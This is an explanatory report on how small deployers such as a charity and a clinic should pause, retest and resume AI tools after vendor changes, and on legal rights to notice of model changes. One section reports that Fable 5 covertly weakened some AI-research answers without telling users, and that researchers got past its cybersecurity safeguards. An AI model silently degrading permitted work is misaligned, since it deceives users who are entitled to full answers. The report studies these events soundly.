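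People who have kept their skills can still struggle with a sudden return to the old way of working. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea who were asked to go without chatbots for four working days. They put tasks off, underestimated how long work would take and accepted lower standards. Some also found that colleagues helped them more than the chatbot had. Most of the ten were students, so a charity's advisers may react differently, but the first few days of a pause will probably be slow.

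None of these studies covers people who have drafted letters with AI for a year and then have to write them alone. A charity can learn more about its own staff from its twice-yearly practice sessions. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar "AI-off practice" for doctors and advise hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. The charity could do this by marking ten replies from each practice session the same way it marks its reference set. If newer advisers do badly, they need more practice before the next pause.

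### Reasons not to go back

The newer version may contain a security fix that the older one lacks. If the vendor changed a filter because people had found a way to extract other clients' details, restoring the old filter would make that possible again. Older models also stop receiving improvements, as with those Anthropic labels legacy. The charity should ask the vendor what else a rollback would remove.

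The older version may also be worse overall. All five of Verint's final candidates to replace Claude 3 Haiku gave more correct answers than it did, by about 5 to 13 percentage points on the company's own questions.

A partial pause can also work better than a rollback. In the charity's own test, the old assistant made 20 errors and the new one made 32. If advisers write the replies about court claims themselves, the new version will make at most 18 errors on the remaining replies. This takes advisers' time but requires nothing from the vendor.

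A rollback to an old model is also temporary. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, so a vendor that returns to it in early December 2026 will have about seven weeks to fix its prompts or find another model. If it does neither, the charity's advisers will have to adjust to the same faulty version a second time.

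## Deciding when to resume

After the charity reports the missing court deadlines, its vendor will probably reply that it has fixed the problem. The charity then has to decide whether its advisers should use the inbox assistant for those emails again. It faces the same decision after a rollback or a change of product, because in each case the tool may differ from the one it last tested.

### Six conditions for switching a tool back on

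The charity's one-page procedure asks the manager to try the tool on saved cases and two advisers to use it for a week. A fuller version has six conditions:

1. The vendor has given a dated account of what changed. "We shortened the instructions on November 9 and restored the old text on November 18" is enough. "We have made improvements" is not.
2. The charity has rerun its reference set on the version its advisers will use, and the results meet a pass mark that the manager wrote down beforehand.
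3. The examples that failed now work. The manager enters each one at least ten times, since the fault appeared in only about half the drafts.
4. A named person has approved the return in the log, with the date and the version, if the vendor has supplied it.
5. The return is limited at first. Two advisers use the tool for a week, and a colleague checks every draft against the client's email.
6. The log states what would stop the tool again, such as one missing court deadline or three other serious errors in a week.

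The assistant used to get 180 of the 200 reference emails right, so before retesting it the manager might set the pass mark at 175 and allow none of the errors that must never occur. If the manager chooses the mark after seeing a score of 171, with a week of emails unanswered, 171 will probably seem close enough.

The third condition can be misleading if the vendor has fixed only the examples it received. For instance, the vendor might add an instruction to mention court deadlines, but the tool could still leave out the date by which a tenant must answer an eviction notice. The charity should therefore send the vendor only some of its failing emails and test the tool on the rest, along with a few new emails about other kinds of deadline.

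Not every pause needs all six conditions. If the manager switched the tool off for an hour because of a broken template, a quick check and a line in the log are enough.

### When the vendor explains nothing

The vendor may not know what changed, or may not want to tell its customers. The charity can ask questions the vendor can answer without revealing how its product works. Is the assistant running the same version as on October 30? Did anything change between November 6 and November 10? Has the vendor reversed that change?

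If no answer comes, the charity should treat the assistant as a new product. It should run the whole reference set, not just the emails that failed, and extend the limited return from a week to perhaps a month. Advisers should keep writing replies about court claims themselves until that month ends, because mistakes in those replies do the most harm.

The same applies if the fault disappears by itself. If the deadlines reappear and the vendor has announced nothing, the tool has probably changed twice. The second change may have fixed the fault by accident, and the next one could bring it back.

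The charity can resume without an explanation from the vendor, because its own tests are better evidence of how the assistant handles its emails now. The manager would mainly use an explanation to decide what else to test. If the vendor says it rebuilt the document search, for example, the manager can test emails that require the charity's guidance to answer.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the charity tests 300 different emails and finds no serious error. The tool may still make serious errors occasionally and have passed by luck. If it makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases with no serious error, the charity can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 emails.

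Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Clean cases | Serious errors are probably below | Approximate chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60% |
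| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The clinic drafts 200 letters a day, so a serious error rate under 1% could still mean nearly two serious errors a day. A rate under 0.1% would mean at most about one a week, but showing this takes 3,000 test cases with no serious errors, and marking them at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

The rule also applies to parts of a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, gives the example of separate limits for patients of different ages or sexes. If all 40 of the charity's emails about court claims are free of errors, that supports only an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate for court claims. For its 20 emails in Polish, which are too few for the shortcut, the exact formula gives a limit of about 14%.

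These limits hold only if the cases are different from one another and resemble the charity's real work. Entering 100 emails three times each shows how much the drafts vary, but it does not count as 300 cases. The markers also have to read carefully, because an adviser who skims 300 drafts can easily miss a faulty tool's errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none.

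Checking whether a known, common fault has gone takes far fewer cases. The assistant was leaving the deadline out of about half its drafts of one old email. If nothing had changed, only about one set of ten drafts in 1,000 would include the deadline every time. If all ten new drafts include it, the manager can be fairly sure that the vendor changed something, though the fault could still occur at a much lower rate.

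A small test can also be enough to end a pause. In the clinic's example, the probability that the update was harmful rose to 31% after the doctors complained, which was above the 27% break-even point for pausing. A harmful update would add six serious errors to every 200 letters (3%), so there is about a 22% chance that it would add none to 50 randomly chosen letters. If the clinic checks 50 letters carefully and finds no serious errors, the probability of harm falls to about 9%. That is below the break-even point, so the clinic should resume.

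The clinic can learn even more from 50 letters if it chooses ones that mention medicines. Five of the six extra errors each day occurred in the 40 letters that did. If the clinic tests 50 such letters, the harmful version would pass only about once in 800 tries. Neither test would rule out a rarer fault.

### What a small deployer cannot establish alone

A charity with 200 test emails can't show that serious errors are rarer than about one in 70. It usually can't find out what caused a fault, or whether the vendor's repair reached every server that handles its requests. It also has too few cases to show that the tool treats smaller groups of clients as well as it treats everyone else.

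If the two advisers handle 20 of the 60 emails that arrive each day, the limited return will add only 100 checked drafts a week. Ten charities that pooled their results from 300 different emails each would have 3,000. The vendor is better placed than any of them because it hears from all its customers. The charity should ask it how many others reported the same fault and when the last report came in.

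### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

A tool may be different when it returns, even if the vendor has fully explained and fixed the problem. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026. It had the same weights as Mythos 5, a model reserved for selected partners, but with additional safety filters. If a filter detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, for example, the older model Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic found at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

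Anthropic had not made all the restrictions visible. When Fable 5's safeguards detected certain requests about building the most advanced AI models, they weakened the answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the policy was in one paragraph of a 319-page document and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours, and some called it sabotage. The next day Anthropic apologized and promised to make the restriction visible by openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

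*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said it had wanted to release the model quickly. A visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. The clinic's letters would almost certainly never have triggered the hidden limits. But a deployer would need about 10,000 clean cases to show that fewer than 0.03% of the tool's answers were affected, and it would have to be able to recognize a deliberately weakened answer.

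On June 12 the US government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that day but kept its other models available. It disputed the decision, pointing out that other public models could do what the government was worried about.

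The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new, stricter filter that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and warns that it flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Five weeks later, Anthropic updated a separate filter that had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut by about 85% the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

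| Date in 2026 | What users of Fable 5 had |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 with visible filters, and hidden limits on some AI-research requests |
| June 11 | Anthropic begins replacing the hidden limits with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 |
| June 12 | No access |
| July 1 | Fable 5 with a stricter cybersecurity filter |
| August 6 | Fable 5 with a narrower biology filter |

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it had got worse, with coding more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had announced. The biology complaints are harder to explain, because Anthropic had not announced a change to that filter in July. These users had used the model for only three days before it became unavailable, so perhaps they were noticing a restriction that had been there from the start.

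The price had changed as well. At launch, Anthropic's paid plans included Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22. After the suspension, they included it for up to half of a user's weekly limit, initially until July 7. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reports a further change, which added the model to some plans from July 20 and left users of cheaper plans to pay for it separately. A charity whose advisers used the model through a subscription would have had to recheck its budget as well as its test results.

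#### What the clinic would have seen

If the clinic's vendor had built the letter assistant on Fable 5, the filters would have mattered more than the suspension. The filters check everything the model reads, including attached files, so a patient's test results could trigger one even if the doctor's request was harmless. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users of Anthropic's apps see which model answered. Vendors that use the API have to set up the switch to another model themselves. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, the vendor's software can receive a response that is marked as successful but contains a refusal code and no text. Depending on the vendor, the doctor might get a letter written by another model, an error message or a blank page.

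The clinic should record which model wrote each test letter, because it might not be the model the clinic meant to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks set for Fable 5, and included those answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In a set of 200 letters, 8% would be 16 letters written by a model the clinic might not know it was using.

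A clinic that approved the assistant in July would also have had a different tool in August. The narrower filter was probably an improvement, since Anthropic expected it to interrupt far fewer questions about lab results and symptoms. But Fable 5 would now write some letters that Opus had been writing, which nobody at the clinic would have tested. Anthropic updated its own services first, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow, so two clinics using the same model through different hosts could have had different filters for a while.

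Anthropic published dated accounts of these changes. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, opens with a changelog that records the switch from hidden to visible limits on June 11. But the company also rewrote the description of the limits throughout the document. Willison (2026) had quoted the original wording the day after the release. Deployers that rely on a vendor's statement should save a copy the day they read it.

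### An approval covers one model on one date

Facchini's startup-investment tests show how quickly a careful test can go out of date. Facchini ran them in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total. Each test sent one model 216 founder profiles 25 times each, or 5,400 requests. The founders' names signaled their gender and origin.

Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. Its preference for founders from elite universities was about four fifths as large as before, relative to the spread of the amounts. Facchini found that the overall pattern of bias had changed, based on a joint test of nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the country of the university (p = 0.005). For example, founders with French names had an advantage over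 those with White American names in 2025 but not in 2026. No single effect remained significant in the strictest test, so the study is better evidence that the pattern changed than of which part changed.

When Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second round, this model showed no detectable change.

The models that replaced the original four also preferred elite founders. This table shows how much more they invested in those founders on average, counting a refusal to invest as zero:

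| Provider | Model tested in 2025 | Its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €13,000 | €25,000 |
| Google | €32,000 | €21,000 |
| DeepSeek | €31,000 | €75,000 |
| Mistral | €24,000 | €20,000 |

The overall pattern of bias differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. For the university preference alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With DeepSeek's replacement, the gap in investment size among the founders it funded fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in how often it funded founders rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. A test that measured only investment size would have shown a large improvement.

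The study has other weaknesses besides its missing version records for 2025 and its single repeat per model. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day but tested the models in the other pairs a year apart, so the passing of time may explain some of the difference. Facchini developed the study's theory after collecting the first two rounds of data and did not check whether people would read the names as intended. The study covers only one invented task. Facchini does not claim that a preference for elite universities is unfair in itself.

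The practical advice is still sound. An approval should record the date, the model name, any version code, the settings and the exact test cases. The charity should test again after a retirement notice, a redirect or a new version code. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, but in Facchini's case three of the four tested models were no longer available by the same route within a year. The charity should not carry test results over to a new version, but it should carry over its list of known weaknesses, since the preference for elite founders survived every replacement.

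### Pressure to resume early

By the second week of a pause, emails have piled up and the charity is still paying for a tool nobody is using. The vendor may also want to close the complaint. It helps to write down the six conditions on the first day of the pause, before anyone is tired. If the manager also has to clear the backlog, someone else should sign the approval. A trustee who has never used the tool could read the log and the test results in half an hour.

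The date a provider restores a model is no evidence that the model is ready for a particular deployer's work. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That was reasonable for a company with many customers who never ask about biology, but a clinic might have preferred to wait.

Sometimes a charity will have to resume before it has met every condition, perhaps because two advisers are ill. It can bring the tool back for emails in which a mistake is easy to correct, record in the log which conditions are unmet, and set a date to turn the tool off again if they are still unmet.

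### The cost of never resuming

A cautious manager can also keep a tool off for too long. In the clinic's example, the fallback costs €800 a day. Once clean tests reduce the probability of harm to 9%, the expected harm of using the assistant is about €265 a day, so each further day of the pause wastes about €535. Over 250 working days, the fallback would cost €200,000. The debt-advice charity would need eight more hours of staff time a day, and if it can't find them, clients with approaching deadlines will wait longer for advice.

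Managers may also keep a tool off because they expect it to be perfect. No affordable test will show that the assistant never makes a serious error, and the advisers make some too. The charity can mark 50 replies that advisers wrote during the pause, using the same list of required points and without telling the markers who wrote them. If the advisers leave out a deadline as often as the repaired tool does, the tool's errors are a poor reason to keep it off, though they may justify having a second person check every court letter.

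After reviewing a pause two or three times, the charity should make a final decision. If the assistant still doesn't meet its conditions after three months, the charity should cancel the contract and plan its staffing without the assistant. It can still use the reference set to test the next product.

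## Legal rights to notice of model changes, and proposals to extend them

A deployer spends much of a pause working out whether and when its tool changed. The vendor or the provider usually knows, but in late 2026 few laws require either to tell the deployer. The EU's AI Act comes closest, though its duties toward deployers mostly cover tools it classes as high-risk, and those duties don't apply yet. Researchers have proposed wider duties, which would bring new problems.

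### What vendors must tell deployers under the AI Act

The Act uses "provider" for two kinds of company. The vendor of a finished tool is normally the provider of an AI system, and the company that trained the model inside it is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The duties owed to deployers fall on the vendor.

Suppose a school buys software that marks exam essays, which is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. The vendor must supply instructions for use, and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the European Commission's copy of the current text, lists what they must contain: the accuracy the school can expect, the circumstances that could affect it, the maintenance the software needs (including updates), and any changes the vendor planned before it first assessed the software against the Act's requirements. The school might read there that the vendor intends to retrain the model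 every summer, but the article doesn't require the vendor to notify the school on the day it does so. The instructions have to be correct, so a vendor whose update lowered accuracy below the stated level would arguably have to revise them, though Article 13 sets no deadline for doing so.

Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 20*, a vendor that has reason to think its high-risk tool breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The vendor must also inform its distributors and, "where applicable", the deployers. The school should therefore hear about a serious fault, but the vendor may not tell it about an update that the vendor considers compliant, even if the software starts to reward longer essays more than teachers would.

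Both articles take effect at the same time as the deployer's duty to suspend a risky tool, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of tool, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. The digital omnibus, the amending law that set these dates, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the law's preamble, the European Union explains that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

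### When an update counts as a new system

The Act has a stronger rule for what it calls a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change to a high-risk tool is substantial if the vendor did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the tool's intended purpose (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The changed tool then needs a new assessment under Article 43(4), as if it were a new product.

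One of Schnurr's examples is close to the problem a small deployer faces. A retailer uses a tool that screens job applicants, and the vendor swaps the model inside it for a newer version that significantly affects its accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the vendor had planned for it. If the school's vendor did the same with the marking software, the school could learn a lot or very little:

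| The vendor's view of the new model | What the vendor must do | What the school learns |
|---|---|---|
| The first assessment covered this change | Stay within the limits it set then | The instructions mention the change, perhaps without a date |
| The change was unplanned and affects compliance | Assess the software again | New instructions come with what is legally a new system |
| The change was unplanned but doesn't affect compliance | Nothing under this rule | Possibly nothing |

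The vendor makes this judgment first. Schnurr points out that the scope of the first assessment determines how much has to be reassessed later. Vendors therefore have an incentive to describe a wide range of future changes at the start, because they can then make many of them without a new assessment. Older tools are exempt, but most lose the exemption when their design changes significantly, so their vendors will have good reason to describe each update as minor.

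When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that helps to run the Act, was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines cover changes to filters and system prompts as well as to the model. He also suggests that they list changes that do and don't count, as European guidance on medical software already does. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would have to follow the guidelines. Its concern about burdening companies is unsurprising, but its account of the gaps is useful to deployers too.

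Some changes cause trouble without being substantial. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital buys four AI systems from different vendors and links them together. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how readily to alert ward staff when a patient gets worse. The first vendor improves its scoring for elderly patients under a plan it declared in advance, so the system needs no new assessment. But a given score now applies to a different group of patients, and the ward alerts may become less reliable although nobody has changed the alert system. That system's vendor may not know that the scores have changed. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it needs to know about the update even though the law treats it as routine.

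It is also unclear, according to Schnurr, how the rules apply to A/B tests, in which only some users get a new version. Two teachers at the school could then be marking with different models on the same afternoon. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

### How a deployer can take on the vendor's duties

An organization that has paused a tool can take on new legal duties through its choice of fallback. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one or gives a high-risk purpose to a tool that was not high-risk. It then has to meet the obligations that would otherwise fall on the vendor, including the required assessment.

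Suppose a council pauses its software for ranking job applicants, and the personnel team replaces it by giving a general chatbot a standard prompt and batches of CVs. Schnurr treats a company that builds such a tool on a general-purpose system as the tool's new provider. It is less clear whether the council would count as a provider if staff only asked the chatbot to summarize CVs and then ranked the applicants themselves. Reading the CVs without AI is slower but avoids the question.

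A deployer in this position does gain a right to information from the original company, which must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the tool fails, and give access for testing. The company owes none of this if it clearly specified that its tool was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

### What model providers owe the companies that build on them

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build AI systems on the model. These vendors can use it to understand the model's abilities and limits. The article does not require the provider to share it with organizations that only use the finished tool.

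Article 25(4) also requires the vendor of a high-risk tool and the supplier of its model to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. A vendor could use this agreement to ask for warning of model changes. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend duties to cooperate to model providers, with penalties for breaches. Article 25(4), as amended, expressly mentions suppliers of AI models but still contains no notice period, and the deployer is not a party to the agreement. Facchini likewise concludes that the Act sets no notice period for changes to the model behind a high-risk system.

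The debt-advice charity's inbox assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, and the charity does not itself build anything on the model. The Act would therefore not entitle the charity to notice if the provider replaced the model. The provider might notify the vendor, but the vendor would not have to tell the charity unless their contract required it.

### Notice in US rules and European consumer law

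Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave deployers more rights to notice. A developer that discovered its high-risk system had probably caused discrimination had to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of within 90 days. It also had to update a public statement about its systems within 90 days of substantially modifying one. A clinic using a tool to send 200 letters each working day would send more than 12,000 in that time. The legislature later postponed the start of the law to June 30, 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it, so a deployer in Colorado should check the current statute before relying on either deadline.

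In memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office advised US federal agencies to seek contracts that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components. A vendor must give this notice only if the contract requires it. A term about new features might also fail to cover a retrained model that keeps its old name. A city council or a group of schools could put a similar term in its own contracts and extend it to changes in existing models, prompts and filters.

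European consumers have a clearer right to notice than most organizations do. Article 19 of the EU's digital content directive (2019/770) covers changes to an app or online service beyond those needed to keep it working as promised. The company can make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company informs the consumer clearly. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can end the contract without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right to end the contract if the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract.

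A volunteer who pays for a chatbot at home can therefore have a right that the charity lacks when it buys the same chatbot for its advisers. The directive's test doesn't depend on how a company classifies its technology. The consumer has to show that the service became harder to use or less useful, which may be difficult with a chatbot whose answers vary.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall argue that phrases such as "material change" leave too much to the companies. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

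- A capability trigger applies when a change moves a system's scores on a set of benchmarks beyond a threshold, significantly alters what it refuses to do in a fixed safety test, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have. The provider must then evaluate the system again in full.
- A drift trigger applies when a system's answers to a large, fixed set of requests shift beyond a threshold. The provider might measure this by comparing the meaning of old and new answers, or by counting how often the system keeps to a required format. It must then update its documentation.
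- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the document search, the routing or the amount of computing the model may use. The provider must then record the change in a log and disclose it within a fixed period.

The first two require someone to measure the system, and Abraham and Bucknall do not settle which behaviors matter most or where to set the thresholds. The third requires only that a company disclose what it did, and it would be the most useful to a small deployer because many of the faults behind past complaints came from these surrounding parts.

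#### A new filter on the clinic's letters

Suppose the provider behind the clinic's letter assistant adds a filter to block dangerous requests about overdoses and leaves the model alone. The filter is too broad, so it also blocks a quarter of the clinic's letters about medicines. That is 10 of the 200 letters the clinic drafts each day. With invented tests and thresholds, the triggers would work like this:

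| Trigger | Result | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: refusals change by at least 5 percentage points on 1,000 risky or borderline requests | Refusals rise from 600 to 680, or 8 points | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift: at least 1% of answers change on 10,000 everyday requests | 40 requests concern doses, and the filter blocks 10 of them, or 0.1% | None |
| Component: the provider changes a filter | It has added one | A dated entry in the log |

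The drift test misses the problem because few everyday requests resemble the clinic's letters. The change affects 5% of the clinic's work but only 0.1% of the test. A narrower filter that raised refusals by two points would not set off the capability trigger either, leaving the clinic to depend entirely on the log.

The example also shows how the proposal could discourage providers from adding filters that make a system safer. The capability trigger covers any significant change in refusals, so adding such a filter could require an expensive evaluation. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for a short test of the filter, including how many harmless requests it blocks, and requiring the full evaluation only for changes that remove protection.

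The triggers leave a bigger gap for deployers, because Abraham and Bucknall designed them mainly for companies that serve models through their own APIs. If the clinic's vendor rewrites its standing instructions to the model, the provider has changed nothing and has nothing to log. To give the clinic a complete record of changes, a law would also have to cover the vendor and require it to pass on the provider's entries.

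#### Legal protection for outside tests

Disclosure is easier to trust if others are allowed to check it, so Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The idea has precedents in copyright law and whistleblower protection.

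In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against competing uses. Press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons. That dispute was between rivals, but legal protection for benchmarking would also help an association that published comparisons for its members, provided that lawmakers accepted product recommendations as noncommercial. The law would have to protect the association from losing its account as well as from lawsuits, since it couldn't run the tests without access.

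### Version records and audits that follow changes

Facchini proposes that every API response include the model name the customer requested, the name of the model that answered, and a fingerprint of the configuration. When Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash in October 2026, the two names would have differed, and a vendor's software could have raised an alert at once, without anyone having to read a changelog.

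A record that listed only names would miss a new filter or a shorter thinking time, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too. The provider also writes the record, and outsiders can't verify it. An honest record would help the charity date a fault even if it was incomplete, but a dishonest one would mislead the charity. However, a provider that falsified records required by law would be taking a much greater risk than one that said nothing.

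Facchini would also make providers announce changes, and would have regulators require a new audit after each relevant one. A retirement notice or redirect would trigger a new audit of a hiring tool even if the last one was only two months old. The employer would have to pay for these audits, perhaps several times a year, because of another company's decisions. Employers would then have a reason to prefer pinned versions and vendors that rarely change models, which might encourage more providers to offer pinned versions.

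Facchini also suggests testing a whole line of models for the same weakness each time a new one appears. This suits small deployers because a regulator or an association could do the testing once for everyone. An employer would learn from the results what to look for in its own tool, such as a preference for elite universities, but not how bad the problem was in that tool.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers companies that modify another company's model and leaves out organizations that use a model as it is. Two of its ideas would still help those organizations. A provider could have a duty to make information about a model's capabilities and limitations readily available, and a company that modifies the model could add its changes to that documentation instead of writing everything again. The charity's vendor would then have one up-to-date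 account of the tool that it could share.

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance, partly because a vendor could cite it when pressing a provider for information. That might help a large vendor, but a small one that the provider can safely ignore would probably need a legal duty to back its request. Williams and colleagues describe responsibility in these supply chains as distributed, since each company controls a different part of the system. Facchini refers to the "problem of many hands", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. A duty to log changes doesn't solve that problem, but it would give the clinic and its vendor the same record of when changes were made.

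### Objections to compulsory notice

A company that has closed a security hole may not want to advertise it, and few of these proposals would require it to disclose the fix in advance. Under the component trigger, it could install the fix first and disclose it within the reporting period, and the entry could give the date and the part that changed without describing the weakness. A long reporting period would leave deployers with much more work to check. The clinic would have 600 letters to check if it learned of a faulty filter after three working days, and 6,000 if it learned after 30. A law could require a bare entry within days and allow more time for the details.

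Thresholds are easier to game, because a provider that knows which test triggers a duty can keep a system's score on that test steady while other behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, though they don't expect either to solve the problem. A provider could also split a large change into smaller ones that each fall just below the threshold. Regulators can prevent that by comparing each new version with the last one that was fully evaluated, rather than with the previous version. The component trigger has no threshold, but a company could comply with an entry as vague as "filter improvements".

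Frequent notices will also go unread. If the charity has eight AI tools and each changes twice a month, it will get 192 notices a year, most of them about changes that don't affect its work. This is a good argument against emailing every change, but a weaker one against keeping a log, because the manager doesn't have to read a log until something goes wrong. If three advisers report missing deadlines on a Thursday, a log entry from Tuesday is useful even if nobody had read it. Vendors can reserve emails for planned changes to the model and changes likely to affect safety. Software could do more of the sorting, but Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers published a changelog that software can read.

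Cost is probably the most serious objection. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens small companies more, and that they may leave the market or not comply. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their triggers would raise costs, expose providers to more audits and limit providers' freedom to make changes. If compliance is expensive, the charity could lose the small vendor that answers its calls and have to use a large, unresponsive one.

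The three duties require very different amounts of work, however. A full evaluation may take a specialist team weeks, while a log entry takes a few minutes, and a competent software company already keeps some record of what it changes. Lawmakers could require the log from everyone and evaluations only from the providers of the most powerful models. Exempting small vendors from the log would be a mistake, because a careless change to the instructions can make a tool omit a court deadline whatever the vendor's size. Adjusting duties to size has a precedent, since the AI Act already includes relief for small companies and the digital omnibus extended some of it to somewhat larger ones.

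An organization without technical staff can respond to a model change without understanding it, so a notice can still be useful. Some people doubt this, because a clinic can't interpret the news that its provider has changed a tokenizer, the part that splits text into pieces for the model. But in the earlier example, the doctors' best response to every update was to write the letters about medicines themselves for a few days, and they needed only the date to do that. An association can interpret the technical entries for its members and decide when to run a pooled test. The law could also require each notice to state, in ordinary language, which kinds of task the company tested and which results got worse.

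### Notice compared with stronger rights

Being told about a change does not allow a deployer to refuse it. Lawmakers could add three stronger rights, and each would help the charity in a different situation:

| Right | What the charity could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Test early, warn advisers and date any fault | The change goes ahead anyway |
| Delay | Finish testing before advisers get the new version | The vendor has to run two versions, and urgent fixes can't wait |
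| Keeping the old version | Avoid a harmful change altogether | Someone has to pay to run and secure it, and the provider may retire the model |
| Leaving | Stop paying for a tool that no longer works well enough | Another product may use the same model |

The other rights depend on notice. The charity can't delay a change it doesn't know about, and it may not realize for months that it has grounds to leave.

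The right to leave is the easiest to grant because it doesn't interfere with how a company runs its service. Consumers already have it under the digital content directive, and some providers' contracts include it. It is least useful to organizations that depend heavily on a tool. A charity that ends its contract on Friday still has 60 emails to answer on Monday, and a rival assistant may run on the same model that caused the problem.

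A right to delay changes would help more with daily work, because it would give the charity time to test without having to negotiate for it. It would suit planned changes to the model. Vendors make smaller changes to prompts and filters too often to hold each one back for every customer, so a dated log is more realistic for those.

A general right to keep an old version would be the hardest to justify. It could force a provider to run dozens of aging models, each for a handful of customers and some with known security holes. The directive is more practical because the company can either keep the old version available or let the customer end the contract.

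Small organizations in Europe might get that choice without a new AI law. The directive protects only consumers, but its preamble leaves EU countries free to extend that protection to others, such as nongovernmental organizations, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms. In a country that did so, the debt-advice charity would get clear notice of changes and could end its contract after a harmful one, whether or not its inbox assistant was high-risk.
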